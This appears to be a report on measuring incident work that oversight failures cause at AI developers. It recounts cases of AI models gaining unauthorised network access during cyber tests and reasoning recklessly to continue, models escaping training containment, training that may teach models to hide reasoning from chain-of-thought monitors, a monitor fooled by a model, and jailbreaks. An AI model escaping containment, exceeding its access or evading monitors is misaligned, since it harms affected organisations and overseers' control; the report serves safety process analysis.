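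The hospital studies partly support this objection. Kneepkens and colleagues found that the share of readmissions judged preventable averaged 28%, but individual studies ranged from 2% to 71%. The studies differed in their patients, their hospitals and their rules for judging preventability. In about two thirds of them, researchers decided beforehand which causes counted as preventable. In one, they gave reviewers no specific guidelines. If two AI companies used different rules, one could report a failure share of 15% and the other 40% even though their oversight was equally good.

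A team that compares its own results over time has an easier task, because it can keep the same written rule. It should expect to revise the rule before the first count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tried its categories on 20 agent runs and found 14 points where they did not fit. Its annotators also disagreed about what kind of error had started each failure, so the paper added a short decision tree for them, then converted the 20 trial records to the revised scheme. The annotators were copies of the AI model Claude, so this is little evidence of whether human assessors would agree. A team would have to measure that for itself.

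The vagueness also matters more when more items are near the boundary. If 20 of 200 items are clearly failure demand and another 30 are ambiguous, the share of failure demand is between 10% and 25%. That range rules out a share of 60% but is too wide to reveal a change of five percentage points.

### Whether hindsight makes every incident look preventable

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by its result. Both could inflate the failure share, because an assessor who starts from an incident already knows that something went wrong.

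*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of four patients and the care they received. The researchers randomly varied whether the doctor learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or neither. For three of the four patients, the table shows the percentage of doctors who judged the care adequate.

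| Case, with the researchers' own rating of the care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. More experienced doctors were no less biased. Doctors also thought a bad outcome had been more likely when they knew it had happened. For the patient with abdominal pain, doctors who knew about the bad outcome estimated its likelihood at 32% on average, compared with 15% among doctors who did not know the outcome.

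Knowing that the outcome was good can also make people too lenient. Three times as many doctors accepted the poor care for chest pain when they knew the patient had recovered as when they did not know the outcome. An assessor might likewise excuse a careless review because nothing serious came of it.

The PCAOB tells auditors to avoid both errors. A deficiency's severity depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, not on whether one occurred. An auditor also may not conclude that a control works because no misstatement has turned up.

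An AI team could apply the same principle by hiding the outcome. It would mix the original change with changes that caused no trouble, then give them to a colleague who knows nothing about the incident, along with the information the first reviewer had. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* describes a partial version, in which reviewers examined the records of a few survivors as well as those of patients who had died.

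If the colleague follows the procedure and finds the fault, the first reviewer probably fell short. If several competent colleagues also miss it, the work is hard to classify as failure demand on the narrow reading, and the assessor should consider whether the procedure gave them enough information to find the fault. The test is imperfect because people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they would on a busy day. It also takes time, so a team might reserve it for the incidents that consumed the most hours.

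Some missed warnings were visible at the time. In 72% of the 95 failed agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The annotators knew that every run had failed, so hindsight may have affected these figures too. But they had to cite a specific step in the record for each piece of evidence and note whether any agent had received it. Assessors of human reviews could do the same. A warning on the reviewer's screen suggests a failure in carrying out the review, while one in a system the reviewer couldn't open suggests a failure of design.

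The assessor should also ask how often the same warning appears when nothing is wrong. Turner and colleagues point out that doctors who act too early on incomplete evidence risk treating people who do not need treatment. Similarly, a reviewer who blocked every slightly unusual change would have stopped the contractors' fault, but might also have stopped hundreds of similar-looking sound changes.

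## Tracing incident work back to the check that missed the problem

When an AI system causes damage, several groups in a company have to respond. Engineers contain the problem and repair the code, evaluators rerun their tests, and lawyers write to the people affected. Each group books the hours to its own projects, so nobody can see how much work one missed fault caused. A team can add up the hours by keeping one record per incident and linking every task to the check that should have caught the problem.

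### Keeping an incident record

The team opens a record when someone confirms an escape, or when a problem got through because a necessary check did not exist. Each incident needs its own record, even if the company announces several together. For example, the announcement covered in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) would need six records.

The record keeper then lists every task that followed, including any investigation, rollback to an earlier version, retraining, re-evaluation, disclosure and outside review. The last three are easier to forget because other departments often do them, so the record keeper should ask those departments directly. The record keeper then applies the three questions from the previous section to each task, since some of the work might have been necessary anyway. The record gives the staff hours for each task, with computer time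 and idle time in separate fields because neither is oversight work by staff.

The record also needs the dates when the fault arose, when the check missed it, and when someone found it. The delay to discovery is the time between the last two dates, which was three weeks in the invented contractor case.

Several checks may have missed the same problem. Suppose the company in that case also ran a nightly scan for changes in access to customer records, which should have flagged the contractors' access on the first night. If it had, repairing the code would still have taken 16 hours. But searching one night of logs might have taken 2 hours instead of 16, and if no contractor had opened a record yet, the company would have had nobody to notify. The table excludes the ten minutes the correction would have taken anyway.

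| Which check works | Incident work | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 hours | 0 |
| Only the nightly scan | 18 hours | 30 |
| The code review | 0 hours | 48 |

The two savings add up to 78 hours, more than the 48 hours actually worked, because both include the same 30 hours. A team should record the 48 hours once, under the earliest check that was responsible for finding the problem and had the information to do so, which here is the code review. It should list the scan in a second field, "also missed", with the 30 hours that its failure added.

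Finally, the assessor codes how the incident relates to earlier ones:

- A first failure has a cause that the company had not met before.
- A recurrence has a cause that staff had already found and marked as fixed.
- A late discovery has a new cause, but the fault went on to affect later work, such as another model, before anyone found it.

The code depends on the direct cause, such as a particular bug. If the evidence is missing, the code is "undetermined". The assessor should note separately whether the same missing check allowed both incidents, because two unrelated bugs can reach a product when nobody tests for either.

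The team can replay an incident before marking its cause as fixed. OpenAI did this after a model took unwanted actions during internal use. Staff reran a small set of the original situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the remaining ones to be low severity.

### What Metric #9 would supply

Chan and colleagues propose a metric for identifying escapes, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", that could provide most of the information about the failed check. It is ninth in their list of fourteen and would sample AI-generated work such as code changes and analyses of experiments.

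| Field in the incident record | Possible source |
|---|---|
| Type of review, and how far AI tools assisted | Metric #9 |
| Description and severity of the defect | Metric #9 |
| Delay to discovery | Metric #9 |
| Context and apparent reason, if an AI system tried to subvert the work | Metric #10, a log of such attempts |
| Staff hours | Metric #8, time tracking, if staff tag their time with the incident's number |
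| List of resulting tasks | Not covered |
| Whether the cause had occurred before | Not covered |

Metric #9 follows a sample of outputs forward in time, while an incident record starts with a problem and works back. A team that has both can calculate figures it couldn't get from either alone. Suppose reviewers examine 400 code changes and catch defects in 27, and another 9 turn out to be defective later. Reviewers missed 9 of the 36 changes known to be defective, or 25%. If the incident records link 108 hours of work to those 9, each missed change led to an average of 12 hours of work.

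Chan and colleagues rate this as the most demanding of their metrics for tracking oversight. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Much code is written partly by humans and partly by AI, so a company would need to label which parts came from each. Later checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI ones.

The restriction to AI-generated work is too strict for measuring failure demand. A person can also write the faulty code that disables a check on an AI system, and the resulting incident creates just as much work as one caused by AI-written code.

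### How Anthropic's graders came to see the chain of thought

The best-documented case of a repeated oversight error concerns reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

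If the grader can also read the chain of thought, it may give lower scores to attempts with alarming reasoning. The model could then learn to leave out that reasoning but keep the behaviour. Developers who want the chain of thought to stay informative therefore try to hide it from graders. If they expose it by mistake, they can weaken a check that the company relies on later.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three incidents in which Anthropic trained against a model's chain of thought (CoT). One, involving Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because it was unclear whether avoiding such training was a priority at all. Another was a technical error that affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

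Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed the largest problem. A technical error had let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

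The Opus 4 case is a first failure. If the company had not decided whether graders could see the reasoning, nobody broke a rule, and the resulting work is failure demand only on the wide reading, which includes badly designed or missing checks. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a stated rule. It added a paragraph to the system card (its public report) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

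The small exposure in Opus 4.6 is also a first failure, since a technical error is a different cause from an unclear priority. The 8% exposure is a late discovery, because one error had affected two earlier models before Anthropic disclosed it. Redwood Research treats the two technical errors as independent, but outsiders cannot confirm this because Anthropic redacted some text at this point in its public update. If the errors shared a bug, and staff had marked it as fixed before training Mythos Preview, the later exposure would be a recurrence.

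Even if the bugs were unrelated, the same missing check may have let both through. Before using a training environment, Anthropic checks it for flaws that would let a model earn rewards without doing the task and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. Its description of this evaluation does not mention testing what the reward code can read. On that evidence, the incident work should be linked to a missing check, not to the existing evaluation, and it counts as failure demand on the wide reading. If someone had the job of testing this and skipped it, the work would also count on the narrow reading.

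The missed check could also be a follow-up search after staff found the first error. Both technical errors affected Opus 4.6, but Anthropic disclosed the tiny one in that model's system card and the much larger one only with Mythos Preview. After finding the tiny error, staff either didn't search the rest of the training run or searched it and missed a far bigger problem. The record should have a field for how widely staff searched after each discovery.

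### What it might have taken to prevent the exposure

Redwood Research suspects, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of all of them. It estimates that noticing the larger error in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

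The estimate of a few hours rests on a simple audit, in which someone inspects 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If a fraction *p* of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode, and would contain eight on average. The auditor would also have to know that a visible chain of thought was a fault, and Redwood Research thinks poor communication may have been part of the problem.

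The same audit would probably have missed the smaller error. That error affected 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the audit on influential parts of training, such as the end, where that error was most common. An automated test could cover far more episodes by changing only the chain of thought in each one, scoring the episode again, and flagging any change in the reward beyond the usual random variation.

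An audit might also have been hard to do before the first affected model, because a representative sample of environments may not have existed yet. But Redwood Research argues that an audit could have found the error in time to protect Mythos Preview. If so, Mythos Preview's exposure was more avoidable than Opus 4.6's, although the same bug caused both.

Anthropic had to work out which models and tasks the larger error affected, assess the possible damage and disclose it. It would probably have done some related work anyway. For example, it tested whether Mythos Preview did worse on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning. A drop in performance could have revealed hidden meaning in the original wording, but performance didn't drop. The test appears in the model's general system card and looks like part of an ordinary assessment, so it is value demand.

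The record should stay open because Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly affected the model's reasoning. It thinks it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where models try to complete a hidden side task without being detected, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposure is only one possible reason, since Mythos Preview was also much more capable. Redwood Research adds that later models could inherit distorted reasoning if they learn from an affected model's chains of thought. That would create more work long after the original repair.

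Redwood Research does not consider the exposures typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In that critique, Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought away from graders. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of error, scanned past training runs, and found that it had made the same mistake without anyone noticing. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

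The tasks around this discovery do not all get the same code.

| Task | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build the detector | Value | It came before the discovery |
| Scan past training runs | Value | The runs needed this check anyway, only earlier |
| Compare grading with and without the chain of thought | Failure | Staff needed to know what the error had done |
| Rerun training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant | Failure | Staff needed an unaffected version for comparison |
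| Test how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought | Undetermined | OpenAI might have done this as ordinary research |
| Obtain an outside review and revise the report | Failure | The error was the subject of the review |

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the chain of thought did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant in how informative it was, by one measure, during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed. It judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models.

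The remaining doubt is about rare cases. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score each time. The model might learn not to mention it, while the average score and the general measure barely changed. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed a warning like this at perhaps 3%. Settling the question would take further experiments, which would also count as failure demand.

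With OpenAI's case included, the four exposures can be coded as follows.

| Exposure | Code | Known work it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | First failure | Clarifying what had happened, with help from the evaluation organisation METR; disclosure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, under 0.01% of episodes | First failure | Disclosure in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, about 8% of episodes | Late discovery | Tracing the affected models and tasks; assessing the effects; disclosure |
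| OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Late discovery | Comparing grades; retraining; outside review; disclosure |

The companies do not appear to have published staff hours for this work, so outsiders cannot yet compare the time spent on the incidents with a couple of person-weeks of prevention. The OpenAI row is the longest partly because the company investigated and explained its error in more detail. A longer list of tasks can reflect a more thorough response rather than a worse failure. A detector that uncovers old errors also raises the measured failure share, which matters when a team compares periods.

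OpenAI's scan may prevent this error from recurring, but Redwood Research warns that grading a chain of thought is only one way to make it less informative. Models also learn from the outputs of earlier, flawed models, and training on final answers can change the reasoning that precedes them. If chains of thought later became less informative, that would therefore be weak evidence that the same cause had recurred.

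### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

A search for problems that earlier checks missed can also miss some. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by one outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but in each case a misconfiguration had left it open.

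Anthropic announced three of the incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

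All four are late discoveries. The January incident was probably the earliest, since it involved an early version of the oldest of the four models, but it was the last one found. If someone had noticed it in January and closed off the internet access, the other three might not have happened. They are not recurrences, because nobody had yet found the cause and marked it as fixed. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the same configuration error appeared in all the tests or the partner made several different ones.

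The earliest check that could have caught the problem was a test of whether the environment could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The original scan of 141,000 transcripts is value demand if those tests needed a review anyway. The search of 481 million is better coded as failure demand, because Anthropic widened it after finding an incident that the original scan had missed. A company that would have run the wider search regardless could argue that it was value demand.

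The team needs to decide what counts as one item. If each automated review in this search counted as an oversight item, the 9.2 million reviews would outweigh all other work in the company's failure share. The team can avoid this by counting the search as one item and recording its staff hours and computer time separately.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. An assessor filling in the cause field of an incident record in July would have entered only the misconfiguration, so the field should carry a date and allow revision.

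The models' behaviour needs its own entry, linked to different checks. Anthropic had reported milder forms of it in earlier system cards, but its pre-release tests did not show that it could be this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. This is a gap in test design, so work that traces to it is failure demand on the wide reading. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single root cause, so the question of recurrence remains undetermined for the behaviour.

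The company has since added tests of this kind. Writing them is value demand, because the company would have needed them anyway. METR's independent investigation, initially planned to last eight weeks, and the notices to affected organisations are failure demand.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But its new monitors that read transcripts afterwards, including the chain of thought, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. That model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. An assessor should not mark the cause as fixed based on the transcript monitors alone.

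### OpenAI's August and September pauses

OpenAI interrupted training twice in two months, and the work around the August pause had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and to early evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities.

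The Hugging Face incident began during internal tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. In response, OpenAI stopped certain research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

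Those decisions are failure demand if the runs could have continued safely under the old controls. Stronger controls for Astra are value demand, because a more capable model would have needed them even without an incident. One task can include both kinds of demand. Suppose staff spent 300 hours moving research runs to more secure systems, and Astra alone would have required 200 of those hours. The record would show 200 hours of value demand and 100 hours of failure demand.

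OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. This gap may have helped the incident go undetected, but the company did not say whether the runs involved were unmonitored. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Once it is routine, it is value demand, even though an incident helped prompt it. The pause is a delay, so a team should not record two weeks of everyone's time as oversight hours.

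The September pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes it to a research model that gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in a restricted training environment's network filtering and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI has since moved its frontier training to environments without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

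OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Testing a new boundary is value demand, since any new containment system needs it. Investigating the September escape and repairing the filtering are failure demand, because the old boundary did not work.

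It is tempting to call September a recurrence, because a model had again got past controls meant to isolate it, a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation. But the outcome does not determine the code. In August, OpenAI had only started to introduce the new requirements, and many research runs were still waiting to move. The right code depends on facts that the public accounts leave open:

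| What happened before September | Code |
|---|---|
| Staff had found and closed the same gap, and it reopened | Recurrence |
| The gap already existed in August, and nobody had found it | Late discovery, if it had affected earlier runs |
| The new controls introduced a different gap | First failure |
| Staff knew about the gap but had not yet closed it | Continuation of the earlier incident, under its existing record |

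*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposes making structured safety documents a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would include investigations of incidents, so OpenAI could use them to report which check missed each problem. If they also gave the date each gap arose and the date staff closed it, outsiders could tell a failed repair from a new fault.

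## Separating repeated red-team findings from new ones

Red-teamers can report dozens of weaknesses in a single model, so a team often has to work out whether an old gap has reopened or a new one has appeared. Finding weaknesses is the red-teamers' job, so the work is normally value demand. But if the company had already marked the same weakness as fixed, the repair failed, and the work resulting from the new report is failure demand. To count this work, the team has to recognise when two reports describe the same weakness.

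### What a red team hands over

A red team usually delivers a list of findings. On the automated platform described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), each finding contains a severity rating, a score for how fully the model complied, the prompt and the model's answer, the attack strategy, tags for industry standards, and a link to the full conversation. Another person can use this information to reproduce the attack, but the findings have no field for why the safeguard failed or whether anyone had reported the weakness before.

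The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to how many weaknesses a system has. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from one exercise the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. That total could reflect thousands of separate weaknesses or a few dozen that were exploited repeatedly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which people submitted 113 reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Staff set 17 aside as not applicable, but the other 96 may describe far fewer than 96 weaknesses.

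Reading the transcripts also rules out some findings. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one testing company reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was work its policy allows, six produced no working exploit, and the other four did not come from Fable 5.1 alone. A company that reclassifies findings about its own product, as Anthropic did here, should let the testers dispute its decisions.

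### Matching findings by cause

The wording of an attack doesn't reliably show which weakness it exploits, because prompts in different languages can exploit the same weakness and nearly identical prompts can defeat different safeguards. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test set of harmful add-ons for AI agents, compares items by exact content, by text after minor formatting changes, and by structure. It keeps these comparisons separate and treats none of them as a definition of "the same attack".

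*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, has a more useful rule. It counts two attacks as distinct if they use different mechanisms, enter through different parts of the system, or need different kinds of access. Attacks that differ only in prompt, target model, goal or consequence count as one. This rule left 284 distinct attacks.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) asked AI models to find six known software bugs. An attempt succeeded only if the model identified the right location, root cause, trigger and plausible impact. Keyword matching could not reliably separate the target bug from others in the same file, so scoring relied on manual review. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, but those successes covered only three distinct bugs. A red team could use impact to confirm that a finding is real, but ignore impact when deciding whether two findings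 match, because one weakness can lead to several kinds of harm.

For each finding, the team should record four things:

- the cause, in a sentence that does not depend on the wording of the attack;
- the affected safeguard, such as the model's own refusal, an approval step, or a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers);
- the version of the model and of its safeguards, since a company can update one without the other;
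- the fix status, which is open, left unfixed on purpose, marked as fixed, or fixed and retested, with a date and a sentence on what the fix should stop.

Without the version and fix status, nobody can tell whether a later attack defeated the fix or reached a system that never had it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reviews patch status in detail for only five selected rounds, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot count every recorded win as a bypass of a patch.

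*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that flaws may carry over from one model to another, so each finding needs a separate fix status for each model. A flaw is a repeat if it appears in a successor that should have inherited the fix, and a duplicate if it appears in another product still waiting for the fix.

The team should also check that the behaviour still breaks the company's rules. For example, Fable 5.1's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked more often. Behaviour described in an old report about this could therefore seem to have recurred even though no fix had failed.

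Suppose an AI agent must ask for approval before it deletes files. A red-teamer discovers that the agent can delete files on shared drives without asking, because the approval rule applies only to a list of storage locations and shared drives are not on it. Engineers add them to the list. The table shows how to label this finding and some later ones.

| Label | How to recognise it | Example | Code |
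|---|---|---|---|
| New | No earlier finding has this cause or a related one | The agent can email customers without approval | Value |
| Duplicate before a fix | The cause matches a finding that is still open | A second tester reports the shared drives before engineers have changed the list | Value, unless the fix is overdue |
| Repeat after a fix | The cause matches a finding that staff marked as fixed, and the tested version should contain the fix | After an update, the agent again deletes files on shared drives without asking | Failure |
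| Variant of a known weakness | The direct cause is different, but the underlying weakness is the same | The agent deletes backups without asking, because they are not on the list either | Depends on the fix |

The codes apply to the red-team finding itself. Under the general classification rule, a new finding can still lead to failure demand if an earlier check should have caught the problem.

### Whether variants are failure demand

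In the file-deletion case, the variant is good evidence that the repair was poor. An engineer who asked why the list omitted shared drives could have replaced it with a rule that covers every location.

Anthropic appears to have reached a similar conclusion about its coding tool, Claude Code. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting software flaws, but gives only one payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause. According to the programme's rules, Anthropic also has a project to fix a family of flaws in the tool's permission step more thoroughly. Until that is done, it will probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates. This is a sensible way to decide payments, but some of those reports might be variants of flaws that staff had already patched one by one, and a team that copied its labels from the bounty system would miss them.

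A new jailbreak is less clearly evidence of a poor repair. Attackers adapt to each defence, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that probably no model can be made fully resistant. If every variant counted as failure demand, the failure share would rise whenever red-teamers worked harder. Broad fixes also risk blocking harmless requests. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Even this targeted fix blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, and one that covered every related technique might have blocked many more.

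A company cannot blame every new variant of a jailbreak on the skill of attackers, especially if it knew that more variants were likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of prohibited request, in every round of its cybersecurity testing. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

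The sentence describing what the fix should stop can help settle these cases, because staff write it before they know what the next attack will be. If that description covers the variant, the fix missed its objective and the finding counts as a repeat. If it doesn't, the assessor asks whether a broader fix was practical at the time. If one was, the work is failure demand under the wide reading. If nobody knew how to make one, or it would have blocked too much legitimate work, the work is value demand.

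Before staff mark a fix as complete, they can check whether it is too narrow by testing it against an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. If a fix stops familiar attacks but not those from an unfamiliar attacker, it has probably left the underlying weakness in place.

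Some findings don't fit neatly under any of the labels. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI engineers first thought certain flaws in an agent were useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time. Only the combination was new. If staff had left the flaws unfixed on purpose, the assessor would have to judge whether that decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

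Because these judgements are uncertain, the team should report variants on a separate line. If 60 findings include 6 repeats and 12 variants, failure demand makes up 10% of findings without the variants and 30% counting all of them.

### What duplicates reveal before a fix

Duplicate findings help a team estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

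Suppose two red teams test a system independently. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are the same. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the system, then the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 flaws

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 (40 × 30 / 12) remain to be found. The estimated total is rough, since it would be 133 if the overlap were 9 and 80 if the overlap were 15.

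The calculation assumes that staff match the findings correctly. If they matched them by wording and recognised only 3 of the 12 shared flaws, the estimate would rise to 400.

It also assumes that the set of flaws stays the same while both teams search, but AI developers often change the system during testing. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's safeguards over more than a month in response to findings, so a team that started late would have tested a different system. Both teams should test the same frozen version, or at least record which version each finding came from.

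The teams must also search independently. OpenAI works with some red-teaming organisations across many launches, and they learn about its safeguards over time. That probably makes them better at finding flaws, but teams with similar experience or tools may find the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if one team tests only biology and the other only cybersecurity, because their findings overlap too little.

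The simple formula works best when every flaw is about equally easy to find, which is unlikely for AI systems. Suppose a model has 50 easy flaws, of which each team finds half, and 200 hard ones, of which each team finds 5%. Each team then finds 35 flaws, with an expected overlap of 13. The estimate is 35 × 35 ÷ 13, or about 94, but the model has 250. A large overlap may therefore mean only that both teams found the same easy flaws. It may not make sense to count every possible jailbreak, so the estimate is best limited to flaws that these teams' methods could find.

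Staff can separate repeated findings from new ones only if they keep the duplicates. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, counts 12 of its findings as confirmed by the software's maintainers, including any that someone else had reported first. It does not claim to have been first to find any of them.

### The repeat rate

The repeat rate measures how often fixes fail:

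repeat rate = repeats after a fix ÷ fixes retested

Suppose a company marked 50 weaknesses as fixed, retested 40 of them, and found that 6 had persisted or returned. The repeat rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. Dividing by all 50 would treat the 10 untested fixes as successes. If three testers report the same failed fix, it counts once in the repeat rate but as three oversight items in the failure share. The company should retest every fix or a random sample, because testing only the doubtful ones would raise the rate.

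A fix can remain untested even after outside testers have looked at the system. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the institute's work would not add that fix to the denominator.

Retesting an AI system takes more than one attempt, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a retest with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Staff should decide beforehand how many attempts to make and what success rate they will accept. OpenAI measured the success rate of its strongest automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6, which fell from 10% of benchmark tasks to 0% after additional fixes.

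Planned regression tests are value demand. When a test shows that an old weakness has returned, investigating it, repairing it again and retesting it are failure demand. Suppose a company spends 20 hours running 200 tests, and four of them find returned weaknesses that take another 30 hours to deal with. The company records 20 hours of value demand and 30 of failure demand. If it skipped the tests, it would record neither, but the four weaknesses would still be there.

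### Whether fixes last across model versions

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a repeat rate. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of established attacks, and searched for new techniques, which roughly correspond to repeats, variants and new findings. It found "no material regressions" among the old jailbreaks, and the variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, which suggests that the earlier fixes mostly held. The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. Outsiders cannot calculate a repeat rate from these results because OpenAI doesn't say how many old jailbreaks it retested or what threshold it used for "material".

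OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI notes in the system card that attacker models wrote the prompts in one fixed test set to defeat earlier models, so it expected the earlier models to score lower.

The UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 are less reassuring. If OpenAI's fixes held and the institute was right to expect similar jailbreaks, the repeat rate could be close to zero even as red-teamers kept finding variants. A company that reported only that rate would seem to have solved a problem that its red-teamers could still exploit.

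Jailbreaks have become harder to find, however. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the institute needed to break some models in its tests rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although every model could still be broken. Red teams with a fixed number of hours may therefore report fewer findings of every type. A company should record the hours its red teams spend so that it does not mistake slower discovery for fewer weaknesses.

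Scores on a safety test can also fall from one model version to the next. On OpenAI's test of how models handle requests for gory content, where higher scores are safer, GPT-5.2 scored 0.877, GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708. This decline in average behaviour would count as repeated findings only if staff had marked particular failures as fixed and those failures had returned.

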